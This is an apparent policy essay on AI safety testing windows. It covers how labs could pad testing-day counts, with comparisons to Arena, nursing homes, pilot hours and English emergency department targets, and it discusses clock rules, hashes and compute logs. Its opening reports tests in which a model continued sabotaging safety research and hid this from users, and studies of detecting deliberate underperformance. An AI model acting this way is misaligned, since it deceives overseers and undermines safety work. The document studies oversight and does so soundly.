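In another test, UK AISI placed the model in situations where sabotage of safety research had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of attempts. In 76% of those cases, it discussed sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it in its messages to the user. At those rates, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 cases of sabotage, about 76 of them undisclosed. Testers without access to the reasoning might mistake many of these for poor work, and another month of testing would produce more such cases without making them easier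 to recognize.

Testers can learn more with access to a model's internal workings. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware that some reckless or destructive actions were transgressive while it was taking them, which is hard to establish from behavior alone. Charnock and colleagues also report that tests limited to a model's inputs and outputs have been unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior).

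But deeper access also has limits. UK AISI told models to deliberately underperform, then tried to detect it. In small models, detectors based on the model's internal activity worked on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that checked its output got worse as tasks became harder. With a larger model and a more complex task, both became less accurate. Written reasoning may also become less useful, and Forkast reports that researchers were worried about a decline in people's ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra.

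Nobody appears to have compared an extra week of testing with a deeper level of access on the same model, so any ranking of the two is a judgment. Access to reasoning or internals seems more valuable when the concern is that a model is hiding something, while time seems more valuable when testers still have to build a test for a skill nobody has measured. Testers may also need time to make use of deeper access, because a team that receives a model's internal data for only three days may not be able to build tools to read it.

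### Time, staff and information

Complaints about short testing windows often involve other shortages too. OpenAI's testers, for example, mentioned resources as well as time. Charnock and colleagues isolate the effect of time by assuming constant staffing, so a longer window means more expert hours. That assumption fails if a lab extends the window but the evaluator moves half its staff to another project.

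Extra staff can replace days only for work that people can divide. If *S* days of work must happen in sequence and *P* person-days can be shared equally among *n* people, the evaluation takes

*S* + *P*/*n* days

Suppose an evaluation has 8 days of sequential work, such as a long run followed by a fix and a retest, and 24 person-days of work that the team can divide. Two people would need 20 days and eight people would need 11. Adding more people could never bring the total below 8 days. The EU Code's 20 days would be just enough for the team of two and would leave the team of eight 9 days to spare.

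Testers also lose time when they lack information. If they don't know the standing instructions that a lab gives its model, they may be unable to tell whether the model can't answer a question or has been instructed not to. With a copy of those instructions, they could settle in minutes what might otherwise take many trials. Sometimes the obstacle is something other than time. A configuration issue in the deployed version kept UK AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5.

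### When days are a fair guide

The number of testing days is most useful for comparing evaluations by the same team, with similar staff, computing budget and access, on model versions equally close to release. In those cases, extra days should mean extra work. They are likely to produce findings if the tests are still hard enough for the model and the model doesn't recognize them. If either condition fails, the value of more time depends on whether the team uses it to build new tests.

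When these details are unknown, a short testing window is more informative than a long one. A team that has a model for three days can't spend two weeks drawing out its abilities, though it may have done that work earlier on a similar model. It also has little time for several rounds of fixing and retesting. Forty days is enough time for both, but doesn't show that either happened. A minimum such as 20 business days can therefore prevent some rushed evaluations, but it can't ensure that testers use the time well.

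## What happened where other organizations were judged on a count

The public record of AI testing windows is short and thin. Regulators and customers have judged other organizations on a single number for much longer, so researchers have had time to study how those organizations respond. Useful cases include a public ranking of AI models, staffing in American nursing homes, the flight hours of American airline pilots and waiting times in English emergency departments. These cases show what forms gaming takes and how outsiders can detect it. They can't show how common gaming is, because researchers tend to look where they already suspect it.

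### A different Llama on the leaderboard

Arena, known in 2025 as Chatbot Arena or LMArena, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. On a scale of this type, a model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests.

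In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The version people could download was different and ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the high-scoring version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers".

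Meta's announcement was literally true, since it did say "experimental". The case is unusual because an insider later spoke about intent, and no comparable testimony exists for any AI testing window. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to start a company and had other complaints about Meta, but Arena's statement independently supports his point about versions.

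Meta had also tried many versions first. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of Arena contests from January to March 2025 and worked out which company had made each unnamed model. They found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs, plus another 16 from Meta in Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then published one that ranked second, 30 places above the downloadable version of Maverick.

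A company that tests many variants and publishes one can gain from luck as well as quality. If the variants' measured scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the expected value of the highest score is above the average by roughly

- 1.5*σ* for 10 variants
- 1.9*σ* for 20 variants
- 2.0*σ* for 27 variants

The size of the gain therefore depends on *σ*, which Arena and its critics disagree about. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a *σ* of about 27. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants, which would need a *σ* of about 65. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread themselves, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena regards any larger gain as a real improvement in the model, and argues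 that helping companies find their best version is good.

In a small experiment on the live site, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different late versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from noise. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google. They never saw the scores of Meta's private variants, so they showed that Meta could have picked the highest scorer but not whether it did.

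Access was uneven in practice, but Arena disputes that it was unfair. Arena says its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as Arena had room for. It also says it helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025, two to three times as many as it did for OpenAI or xAI.

Companies that used the site heavily could also train on what visitors asked. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's further training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not hold for human voters.

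Arena's later rules address luck and substituted versions separately. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a pre-release score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. New votes reduce the effect of luck, but they would not have helped if Arena had kept collecting them on Meta's customized version. So if a model appears on the leaderboard before release, the company must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until Arena can retest it. Both rules remain in Arena's newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Companies can still test several variants in private, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time.

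Of the four cases, this one is closest to AI safety testing because it involves the AI labs themselves. At least one major lab, Meta, chose which version of its model produced the public number it was judged on. A lab could do the same with a testing window by giving evaluators an early checkpoint so that the count starts sooner. Meta's substitution was discovered within days because anyone could run the downloadable model and compare. But outsiders can't rerun a testing window, and they may not have the checkpoint that the evaluators used.

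### Payroll records in nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programs, has published information on nursing home quality since 1998. In 2008 it added star ratings, including one for staffing (*Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*). Families use these ratings to choose a home, so a home benefits from reporting many hours of nursing care.

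For years nursing homes reported their own staffing figures, which covered only a short period around each home's annual inspection. Researchers described the figures as "subject to reporting bias" and "rarely audited to ensure accuracy", according to VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). In 2017 CMS began requiring homes to submit daily staffing data from payroll records, and in spring 2018 it started basing its public measures on these records.

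*Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) was among the first studies of a full year of the new data, from April 2017 to March 2018 according to Physician's Weekly (2019). The researchers compared each home's staffing with the level CMS expected, given how much care its residents needed. Of more than 15,000 homes, 54% met the expected level less than 20% of the time, according to Vanderbilt Health. For registered nurses, the most highly trained nursing staff, 91% of homes met the expected level less than 60% of the time.

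Because staffing varies from day to day, a home whose typical day was exactly at CMS's expected level would still miss it about half the time. But most homes met the level on fewer than one day in five, so they were usually understaffed by CMS's standard. The expected level is a benchmark for CMS's ratings rather than a legal minimum, so these homes were not necessarily breaking the law.

The payroll records also showed lower staffing than the homes had reported. Grabowski told VUMC News that this was likely because payroll records are harder to exaggerate than a home's own report, and because homes had unusually many staff on duty around their inspections. A home that brought in extra nurses for inspection week could report its hours accurately and still mislead families about the rest of the year. It could also do so unintentionally, if the inspection happened to fall in a well-staffed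 period.

A comparison of weekdays and weekends gives an idea of how much the choice of days can matter. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, tracked about 15,650 homes and found an average of 3.85 hours of staff time per resident per day, of which registered nurses provided 0.66. Staffing was about 17% lower on weekends, and 38% lower for registered nurses. From these figures:

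| | Weekday | Weekend day | Seven-day average | Overstatement if only weekdays count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nursing staff, hours per resident | 4.05 | 3.36 | 3.85 | 5% |
| Registered nurses, minutes per resident | 44 | 28 | 40 | 12% |

CMS changed the source of the data and the days it covered at the same time, so these studies can't separate the effect of better records from the effect of covering the whole year. The distinction matters for AI testing because an evaluator's records could correct a lab's exaggerated count of working days, but records covering only the week with the final checkpoint wouldn't show what happened in the three weeks before it.

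It is also unclear how much homes changed their behavior. The new data exposed low staffing, but Geng and colleagues studied a single year, and a home shown to be understaffed might have hired more nurses or simply accepted a lower rating. CMS has since made fuller use of the records, including through major changes to the staffing rating in July 2022. But *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, published in 2026, argues that the CMS turnover measures based on these records miss a growing number of short-term workers.

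The hours seem worth counting. Williams and colleagues found that homes with more staff tended to do better on health inspections and measures of residents' care, though better-run homes might have more staff for other reasons. The payroll records were useful because homes already had to keep them to pay people. The closest equivalents in AI testing are access logs and evaluators' timesheets, which also exist for other purposes.

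### Fifteen hundred hours in the air

Relatives of people killed in a 2009 regional airliner crash lobbied Congress for stricter standards. Congress responded in 2010 with a law that required new first officers, who fly beside the captain, to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes at least 1,500 hours of flight experience. Previously, airlines could hire first officers with a commercial certificate, which takes far fewer hours.

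The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots most resembles the EU Code's 20 business days, because it sets a minimum and much of the time can be filled with little effort. AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) describes aspiring airline pilots who build up hours by teaching beginners or towing advertising banners. Both have some value; a flight instructor, for example, has to react to other people's mistakes. But an hour of towing a banner in good weather adds as much to the total as an hour of flying on instruments through cloud.

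The rule does limit how pilots can fill the time. ALPA (2026), the pilots' union, lists minimums of 500 hours of cross-country flying, 250 in command, 100 at night and 75 on instruments. One flight can count toward several of these minimums. Even with no overlap, they add up to 925 hours, which leaves 575 of the 1,500 hours (38%) for flying of any kind.

Pilots with some other kinds of training can also qualify with fewer hours, and military pilots need 750. In 2022 Republic, a regional airline, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let graduates of its own academy qualify at 750 hours too. The FAA refused because Republic had not shown that its program was equivalent to military experience. This demand was reasonable, but the FAA held the exception to a stricter standard of evidence than the rule. An observational study of cockpit crews described by the Flight Safety Foundation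 used 1,500 hours as its dividing line because the industry did, and noted "little or no scientific evidence" behind such thresholds.

Studies of newly hired pilots don't suggest that more flight hours are always better. A 2010 study by professors at aviation colleges looked at who failed to complete an airline's initial training. AOPA's *So you want to be an airline pilot?* gives the failure rates as 4.4% for pilots with fewer than 500 hours, 3.4% for those with 501 to 1,000 and 7.9% for those with more than 1,500. The *2015 Pilot Source Study* summarizes a follow-up of 4,024 pilots whom seven other regional airlines hired between 2005 and 2011, in which pilots with 1,001 to 1,500 hours did best. In both the 2010 study and the follow-up, pilots with aviation degrees did better.

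These results are weak evidence against the rule. Airlines could be choosy about pilots with few hours, so those they hired may have been unusually promising, while some pilots with many hours may have applied late because other airlines had turned them down. The 2012 study used data from whichever airlines were willing to supply it. If its researchers taught in aviation programs, as those on the 2010 study did, they also had a stake in the finding about degrees. Most importantly, completing a training course is different from avoiding a crash. Still, the studies make it hard to believe that total hours are a good measure of readiness, because the failure rate was more than twice as high in the group with the most hours as in the group with 501 to 1,000.

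Supporters of the rule point to the improvement in airline safety since Congress passed it. FLYING's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training* says nobody has tied this improvement to the rule with solid data. ALPA itself also credits better training in recovering from a loss of control, stricter limits on working hours and new systems for managing safety. If airlines made all these changes over the same period, a fall in accidents can't show which of them worked. ALPA also has an interest in the rule because it makes qualified pilots scarcer.

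Accidents are too rare to settle the question anyway. Suppose US airlines would have averaged three fatal crashes a decade without the rule. If crashes happen independently and the rule has no effect, the chance of a decade with none is e⁻³, or 5%. So ten years without a fatal crash would only just be persuasive evidence that something had improved. The Air Current doubts that good evidence linking flight hours to accidents will ever exist, but thinks the rule may have helped indirectly by giving pilots more power to push back. If so, the benefit came from a change in the labor market rather than from the hours themselves.

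In AI testing, a 20-day minimum might similarly give an evaluator more leverage when it asks for more access, even if some of the days are idle. Catastrophes caused by a released model would also be rare regardless of how long testing lasted, so a lab with a long testing window and no catastrophes would not have shown that the window prevented them.

Pilots' hours are spent flying, but a count of testing days can include days when testers have no working model. The flight-hour rule is also more specific, with minimums for night and instrument flying, while the EU Code has no separate minimum for work on the final checkpoint.

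### Four hours in the emergency department

England's target for emergency departments sets a maximum wait, not a minimum. From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and the government lowered this to 95% in 2010. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* notes that hospital managers could lose their jobs over poor results. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice the average payment it received for treating one.

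*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) covers 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. A graph of how long patients stayed has a large spike just before four hours. The four-hour target almost certainly caused the spike, because data from a major American hospital have no such spike.

Gruber and colleagues tested whether hospitals had produced the spike by recording false times. They looked at the last digit of each recorded stay. If staff record times honestly, the digits 0 to 9 should be about equally common, whereas staff who routinely changed 245 minutes to 239 would produce too many nines. By this test, fewer than 1% of the records were likely to be wrong. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. Hospitals willing to falsify records would presumably have changed a few more and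 avoided the fine. The digit test could miss false times spread evenly across the digits, but the spike also appears in admissions and costs, which are harder to fake.

The researchers had no systematic data from before the target and no hospitals to compare with, because the target applied to every major emergency department. They used a method economists had developed to study taxes. They fitted a smooth curve to the stays the target was unlikely to affect, those under 180 minutes or over 400, and extended it across the gap to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target. The number of extra patients just before four hours should equal the number missing afterward, and the researchers used this to set the 400-minute limit.

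They then had to separate two reasons why patients in the final hour before the limit looked different. Some were sicker patients who would otherwise have stayed longer, and their presence alone raises the rates of admission and death in that group. The rest of the difference is the effect of the target on how doctors treated people. For patients in the affected range, Gruber and colleagues estimated these effects:

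| Outcome | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the department | −21 minutes | −8% |
| Tests per patient | +0.1 | +4.6% |
| Share admitted to the hospital | +4.6 points | +12% |
| Cost of later hospital care, 30 days | +$126 | +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 points | −14% |

Many of the extra admissions look like gaming. They cost the government more, but the patients did not get significantly more procedures or stay in the hospital significantly longer. Gruber and colleagues conclude that these admissions were largely placeholders, which stopped the clock by moving patients to another part of the building.

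Even so, fewer patients died. The reduction was smaller after a year, at about 3%, which the researchers convert to a cost of roughly $43,000 per year of life saved. The main results are the same in the version Gruber and colleagues published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2023.

The deaths could have fallen because patients got treatment sooner or because hospitals admitted more of them. The researchers compared groups in which the target had changed one but not the other. Patients with more severe diagnoses had larger reductions in waiting times and deaths, but not larger increases in admissions. When wards were crowded, hospitals could admit fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about as much. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits, not the placeholder admissions, saved lives.

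The study is careful, but it has to assume that the patients whom hospitals hurried through were typical of those who would have stayed more than four hours, which can't be fully tested. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they came by ambulance, but the hurried patients were slightly more likely to be women and had somewhat worse medical histories, which would, if anything, lead the study to understate the benefit. The estimate also covers only the effect of the four-hour limit itself, with hospitals' staff and computer systems held constant, so it leaves out the lasting changes that hospitals made to meet the target.

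Other evidence is mixed, though mostly favorable. Before the target, 76% to 95% of patients at nine English hospitals left within four hours, and afterward 86% to 99% did, according to a study summarized by NEJM Clinician. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) argues from complete national data that England should keep the target, because waits much longer than four hours kill some of the patients hospitals later admit. The Health Research Council of New Zealand describes a looser target there, which researchers associated with fewer deaths and little change in admissions. Hospitals met it partly by moving patients out of emergency departments faster and partly by building new facilities, including short-stay observation units. According to Open Forum, a study of 16 Australian hospitals found that a four-hour limit reduced crowding, but the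 study did not settle whether the limit reduced deaths.

The English result does not transfer directly to AI testing, because the four-hour target is a maximum and a testing window is judged as a minimum. Long waits harm patients, so shortening them helps patients even if the hospital does it only to satisfy officials. Extra days in a testing window don't make a model safer unless somebody uses them. A lab also games a minimum by lengthening the count rather than shortening it.

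The 30-day cap in the American order is closer to the hospital target, because government testers may rush to finish in time, as doctors rushed to decide before the fourth hour ended. The cap could help by preventing idle time, but it could also lead testers to report a difficult finding as inconclusive. There is no public evidence yet of either effect.

### What carries over to testing time

People or organizations adapted to the count in all four cases, but mostly without inventing numbers. Meta said that its model was experimental, pilots really flew their hours, and fewer than 1% of the English records appeared false even though managers' jobs were at stake. The old nursing home reports are the most likely exception, though their figures combine exaggeration by the homes with real increases in staff around inspections. If AI labs behave similarly, false dates will be rare. Most padding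 will come from the choice of version and of which days to count, so checking that the dates are accurate would miss nearly all of it.

The extent of gaming also varied within each group. On Arena, Meta had 27 private models while Reka, a small startup, had one. Some English hospitals had met the four-hour limit for most patients before it became compulsory, so they had less reason to change anything. One lab padding its testing window therefore doesn't mean that every lab does, and the average lab is a poor guide to the worst.

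Better records exposed misleading numbers in two of the cases, and both times someone other than the organization's publicity staff could check them. Arena tested the downloadable Llama, and CMS obtained payroll data for every day of the year. It is less clear whether exposure changed behavior. Geng and colleagues did not follow nursing homes long enough to see whether they hired more nurses, and no published study compares behavior before and after Arena's new rules. The argument for independent records of AI testing therefore rests more on their ability to reveal padding than on proof that they deter it.

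A gamed measure could still do good if what it counted was close to the goal. In England the count was waiting time, which is itself dangerous for some patients, and deaths fell despite wasted admissions. Flight hours are less closely tied to safe flying, and after more than a decade their supporters still have no solid evidence of a benefit. Days of access to an AI model are probably more like flight hours, because they give testers a chance to find problems, just as hours in the air give a pilot a chance to learn.

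This comparison favors a modest minimum over a demanding one. The multitask model predicts some real work alongside the padding, and the English hospitals did both on a large scale. But the same approach can't yet measure the effect of the 20 business days in the EU Code. Gruber and colleagues had millions of visits and could count deaths. A similar study of AI labs would need at least hundreds of dated windows and a comparable outcome, such as serious flaws discovered only after release. So far there are about a dozen windows and no agreed list of flaws.

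## Rules for when the clock starts and who keeps it

If most padding comes from choosing which version and which days to count, a regulator could keep the day count but define it more tightly. A clock rule defines when a testing period starts, stops and restarts, and which checkpoint it covers. The published European and American texts give a number of days without a complete clock rule. In the second half of 2026, several writers proposed stricter rules. Most of them wanted to slow labs' use of new models in their own research, with better safety testing at most a secondary aim, but they had to settle the same details.

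### Filing a fingerprint of the model

The proposal that annawang published in November 2026 has the most precise starting point:

1. During training, the lab saves a checkpoint and computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).
2. The lab files the hash with an auditor, which starts the clock.
3. For the next X calendar days, the lab may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may also keep training it, which produces new weights with a new hash.
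4. After X days, the lab's staff may use the checkpoint for other work.

A legislature would set X, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. annawang expects the increase because more capable models have problems that take longer to appear, for instance when many copies work together or a task runs long.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of them. Finding two different files with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Any retraining therefore gives the model a new hash, as does a harmless change such as rounding the weights to make the model cheaper to run. The auditor never needs a copy of the weights, so filing the hash adds no risk of theft.

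If two hashes match, the weights are identical, and the filing date shows that they existed by then. A match doesn't show that anybody tested them, and it shows that the lab's servers run them only if someone the auditor trusts computes the hash on those servers. The weights are also only part of the system people use. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, notes that outsiders can't currently confirm that the system a lab tested is the one they are using, or that the record of the tests is complete. Tang compares this with commercial operating systems, where each component now normally has its own hash. A lab could likewise file hashes of its filters and standing instructions. That would have helped with GPT-5.5, where UK AISI could not test the final safeguard configuration and a hash of the weights alone might have matched throughout.

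A mismatch is harder to interpret, because hashes don't show how much two models differ. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a paper on how rivals could verify an AI treaty, lists covert evasion, random hardware error and faulty software as possible causes. Accepting malfunction as an excuse makes cheating safer, but if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will wreck the agreement. An auditor of AI labs would need a trial period to learn which mismatches are routine.

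### When the model changes

annawang's rule covers internal use, but a regulator could apply it to public release too. In the earlier example, a lab gave testers its release candidate on May 1, replaced it on May 19 and released the new version on May 22. With a 10-day wait from filing, the lab could not release the new version before May 29, and the days before May 19 would not count. The rule therefore stops a lab from starting the clock with a weak checkpoint, from changing the model without restarting the count, and from crediting a new model with its predecessor's testing. Idle days are another matter. The lab is supposed to test throughout the wait, but an auditor who has only a hash and a date can't tell whether it did.

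The main drawback is that repairs take longer. Suppose testers find a flaw on day 80 of a 90-day wait. If the lab retrains the model to fix it, the wait starts over and the repaired version can't go into use until day 170 at the earliest. The lab could avoid the new wait by putting a filter in front of the model, which leaves the weights and the hash unchanged, so a strict rule gives labs a reason to choose shallower repairs. The emergency exception in annawang doesn't solve this problem, because it lets the auditor approve one named checkpoint early only to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newly patched one could counter. A standards body or legislature then confirms or revokes the approval.

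Labs would probably ask for another exception, for models "sufficiently similar" to one that has already waited. This would bring back the judgment that the hash was meant to remove, and small changes could add up. If each version may fail safety tests up to 1.25 times as often as the one before it, the permitted failure rate after five updates is 1.25⁵, or about three times the original. Comparing every version with the one originally filed would prevent this drift. But someone would still have to measure the difference, and in the earlier calculation, detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% took about 2,300 trials on each version.

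A shorter new waiting period after each change would be easier to enforce. A lab might have to wait 30 days, with at least 10 of them on the final weights. A repair on day 20 would then not lengthen the wait, and a repair on day 28 would extend it to day 38. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) mentions a version based on capability, in which a lab may use any model no more capable than those it trained X months ago. A repaired model would then keep the original's date as long as the repair didn't make it more capable. This rule makes sense for slowing research, but it is risky as a safety rule because retraining can make a model behave worse without making it more capable.

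### Which models have to wait

annawang would apply the wait to a whole model family once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt. The choice of comparison matters more than it may seem. Suppose "substantially" means 5 points on some index of capability. A lab that improves its model by 4 points avoids the wait, but its next 4-point improvement puts it 8 points above the last model that waited, so the wait applies. If the rule compared each model with its immediate predecessor, the lab could go up in 4-point steps indefinitely.

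A lab could still avoid the wait by underestimating its model's capabilities, because the lab makes the first measurement. annawang would penalize a lab that treats a model as exempt and later finds that it wasn't, but doesn't specify the size of the penalty or the deadline for reviewing an emergency approval. Without a large penalty, a lab would have little reason to look hard for capabilities that would bring its model under the rule.

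annawang lets training continue during the wait, because a halt would give labs a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. The post adds that a halt would also create an "algorithmic overhang", meaning that better methods would accumulate during the pause and take effect all at once.

But if filing has no downside, a lab has the opposite incentive. It could file a checkpoint every day, and after the first ten days, one would clear each day. If testers can examine only one checkpoint a week, six out of seven would clear untested. To prevent this, a rule would have to clear only checkpoints with a record of actual tests.

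### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a possible US law. One aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, at the extreme without any human involvement. A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

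Amodei's wording exempts models that are only slightly more capable, and a lab could use even a covered model for safety research or sell it to customers during the wait. His passage on the waiting period, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), doesn't name the event that starts the clock. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) assumes that the wait follows training. An August proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had also used the end of training, and would let labs use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. But the end of training is vague, since a lab can call a model finished and then train it some more.

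The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock at public release. Under the rule in Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, a lab could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. A lab can't backdate a public release. Patel's main argument, though, is that a lab shouldn't trust a model to build the next one if it doesn't trust that model with the public.

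The event that starts the clock can matter as much as the number of days. Suppose a lab finishes a model's main training on June 1, retrains it until June 20, hashes the final weights that day, and releases the model on July 10. A 60-day wait ends on July 31 if it starts when the main training ends, on August 19 if it starts at the hash, and on September 8 if it starts at release.

Starting the clock at release gives a lab in a hurry to build its next model a reason to release the current one sooner, with less testing beforehand. Patel says labs should still take the time they need to make models safe, but the rule would not require it. Somebody would also have to decide when one model's time in public counts for another. In Patel's example, a lab could use Anthropic's Mythos for internal research only if Fable had been out for public use. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model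 release*, supports the amendment but is less convinced that a trouble-free period in public shows that a model is safe to use for building successors.

Delaying only the public release would be worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against doing this without also delaying development and internal use. According to an investor letter that Patel cites, about a third of all use of Claude is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. A delay to the public release would not cover that internal use. None of these waits protects the weights either, and METR points out that just storing a powerful model's weights can be a security threat because someone might steal them.

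### How much the waits would delay

The estimates of what a waiting period would achieve use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Lifland, who works there, gives median delays for two milestones, when AI fully automates AI research and when it can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock ran the group's latest model for superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
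|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | – |

Lifland's figures for the 60–90 day wait assume, generously, that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. They are medians of wide distributions. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same group's modeling. Gould and Bostock say the delay is modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

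The delay can still exceed the wait, because each generation of models starts from a slower one. A stripped-down model shows roughly how. Let *C* be the capability of a lab's newest model, and suppose that research speed is proportional to the capability of the newest model that staff may use, which is *L* days old:

d*C*/d*t* = *r* × *C*(*t* − *L*)

*C* then grows at a rate *λ*, where *λ* = *r*e^(−*λL*). For short waits, *λ* is close to *r*(1 − *rL*), and the time *C* takes to grow by a factor *K* rises from (ln *K*)/*r* to about (ln *K*)/*r* + *L* ln *K*, a delay of about *L* ln *K*. A 60-day wait therefore delays a tenfold increase by about 138 days, or 2.3 days for each day of waiting. This calculation leaves out nearly everything in a serious forecast, but its result falls between the ratios from Gould and Bostock's figures, which are 2.1 for the longer wait and 2.6 for the shorter.

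These estimates measure how much progress slows, and they would be the same if nobody tested anything during the 60 days. Days of waiting can mislead even as a measure of slowing. Lifland estimates from his model that Anthropic's decision to delay a training run by six weeks, while its other research continued, would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. At 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, gaining one extra year would take a wait of about 174 days, and probably longer, because the ratio falls as the wait grows.

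### Logs and published dates

A clock rule needs a record that a lab's publicity staff can't rewrite. Payroll records filled this role for nursing homes, and labs' own computing logs could do the same here. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database of every job a company runs. For internal use of a model, each entry would include the account, the model, the time window, the chip hours and the amount of text processed. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. The database is meant to show how much computing goes into making AI more capable, but its entries would also reveal a lot about a testing window.

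An auditor could use the logs to find every job that used a filed checkpoint. Ordinary research jobs run before the end of the wait would break the rule. Long stretches with no jobs would suggest idle time, which the auditor could check against the evaluator's record of working days. Tight usage limits would result in small amounts of text per day. Logs can therefore reveal idle and slow days that a hash can't. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nobody can verify a delay on internal use without this kind of monitoring, because a lab could break the rule on unmonitored computers.

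Such logs are expensive to build and still have serious gaps. Dean and Larsen worry most about computing outside the company's own records and research put in the wrong category, and note that both can happen without outright deception. In a testing window, staff might label ordinary research as safety testing. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies try hard to cheat. For a company with 500,000 chips, 6% is 30,000 chips, enough to run OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in about a day. A log could therefore show how a company divides its computing but still miss the forbidden use of one checkpoint.

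Publishing dates is much easier. If the lab and the evaluator each reported the first and last day of access, the checkpoints and the days worked, readers could spot gaps and disagreements. Even the best timelines don't include all of this. For GPT-5, miclchen notes that it is unclear whether METR still had access on release day. A lab could keep the dates hidden by withholding approval to publish them, as OpenAI's contracts allow, and an evaluator that depends on the lab for future access may not press for it. A standard form for all evaluators would help, because filling it in would not look like an accusation and readers would notice a blank.

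### Penalties and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 penalizes false or misleading safety statements, but its $1 million maximum is small for a leading AI company. If a lab pads its reported testing time by 20 days, the maximum fine comes to $50,000 per padded day, or an expected $5,000 if the lab sees a one in ten chance of being fined. If the lab earns $5 million a day from a new model, releasing it 20 days early brings in $100 million. Most of the deterrence would have to come from bad publicity and angry customers.

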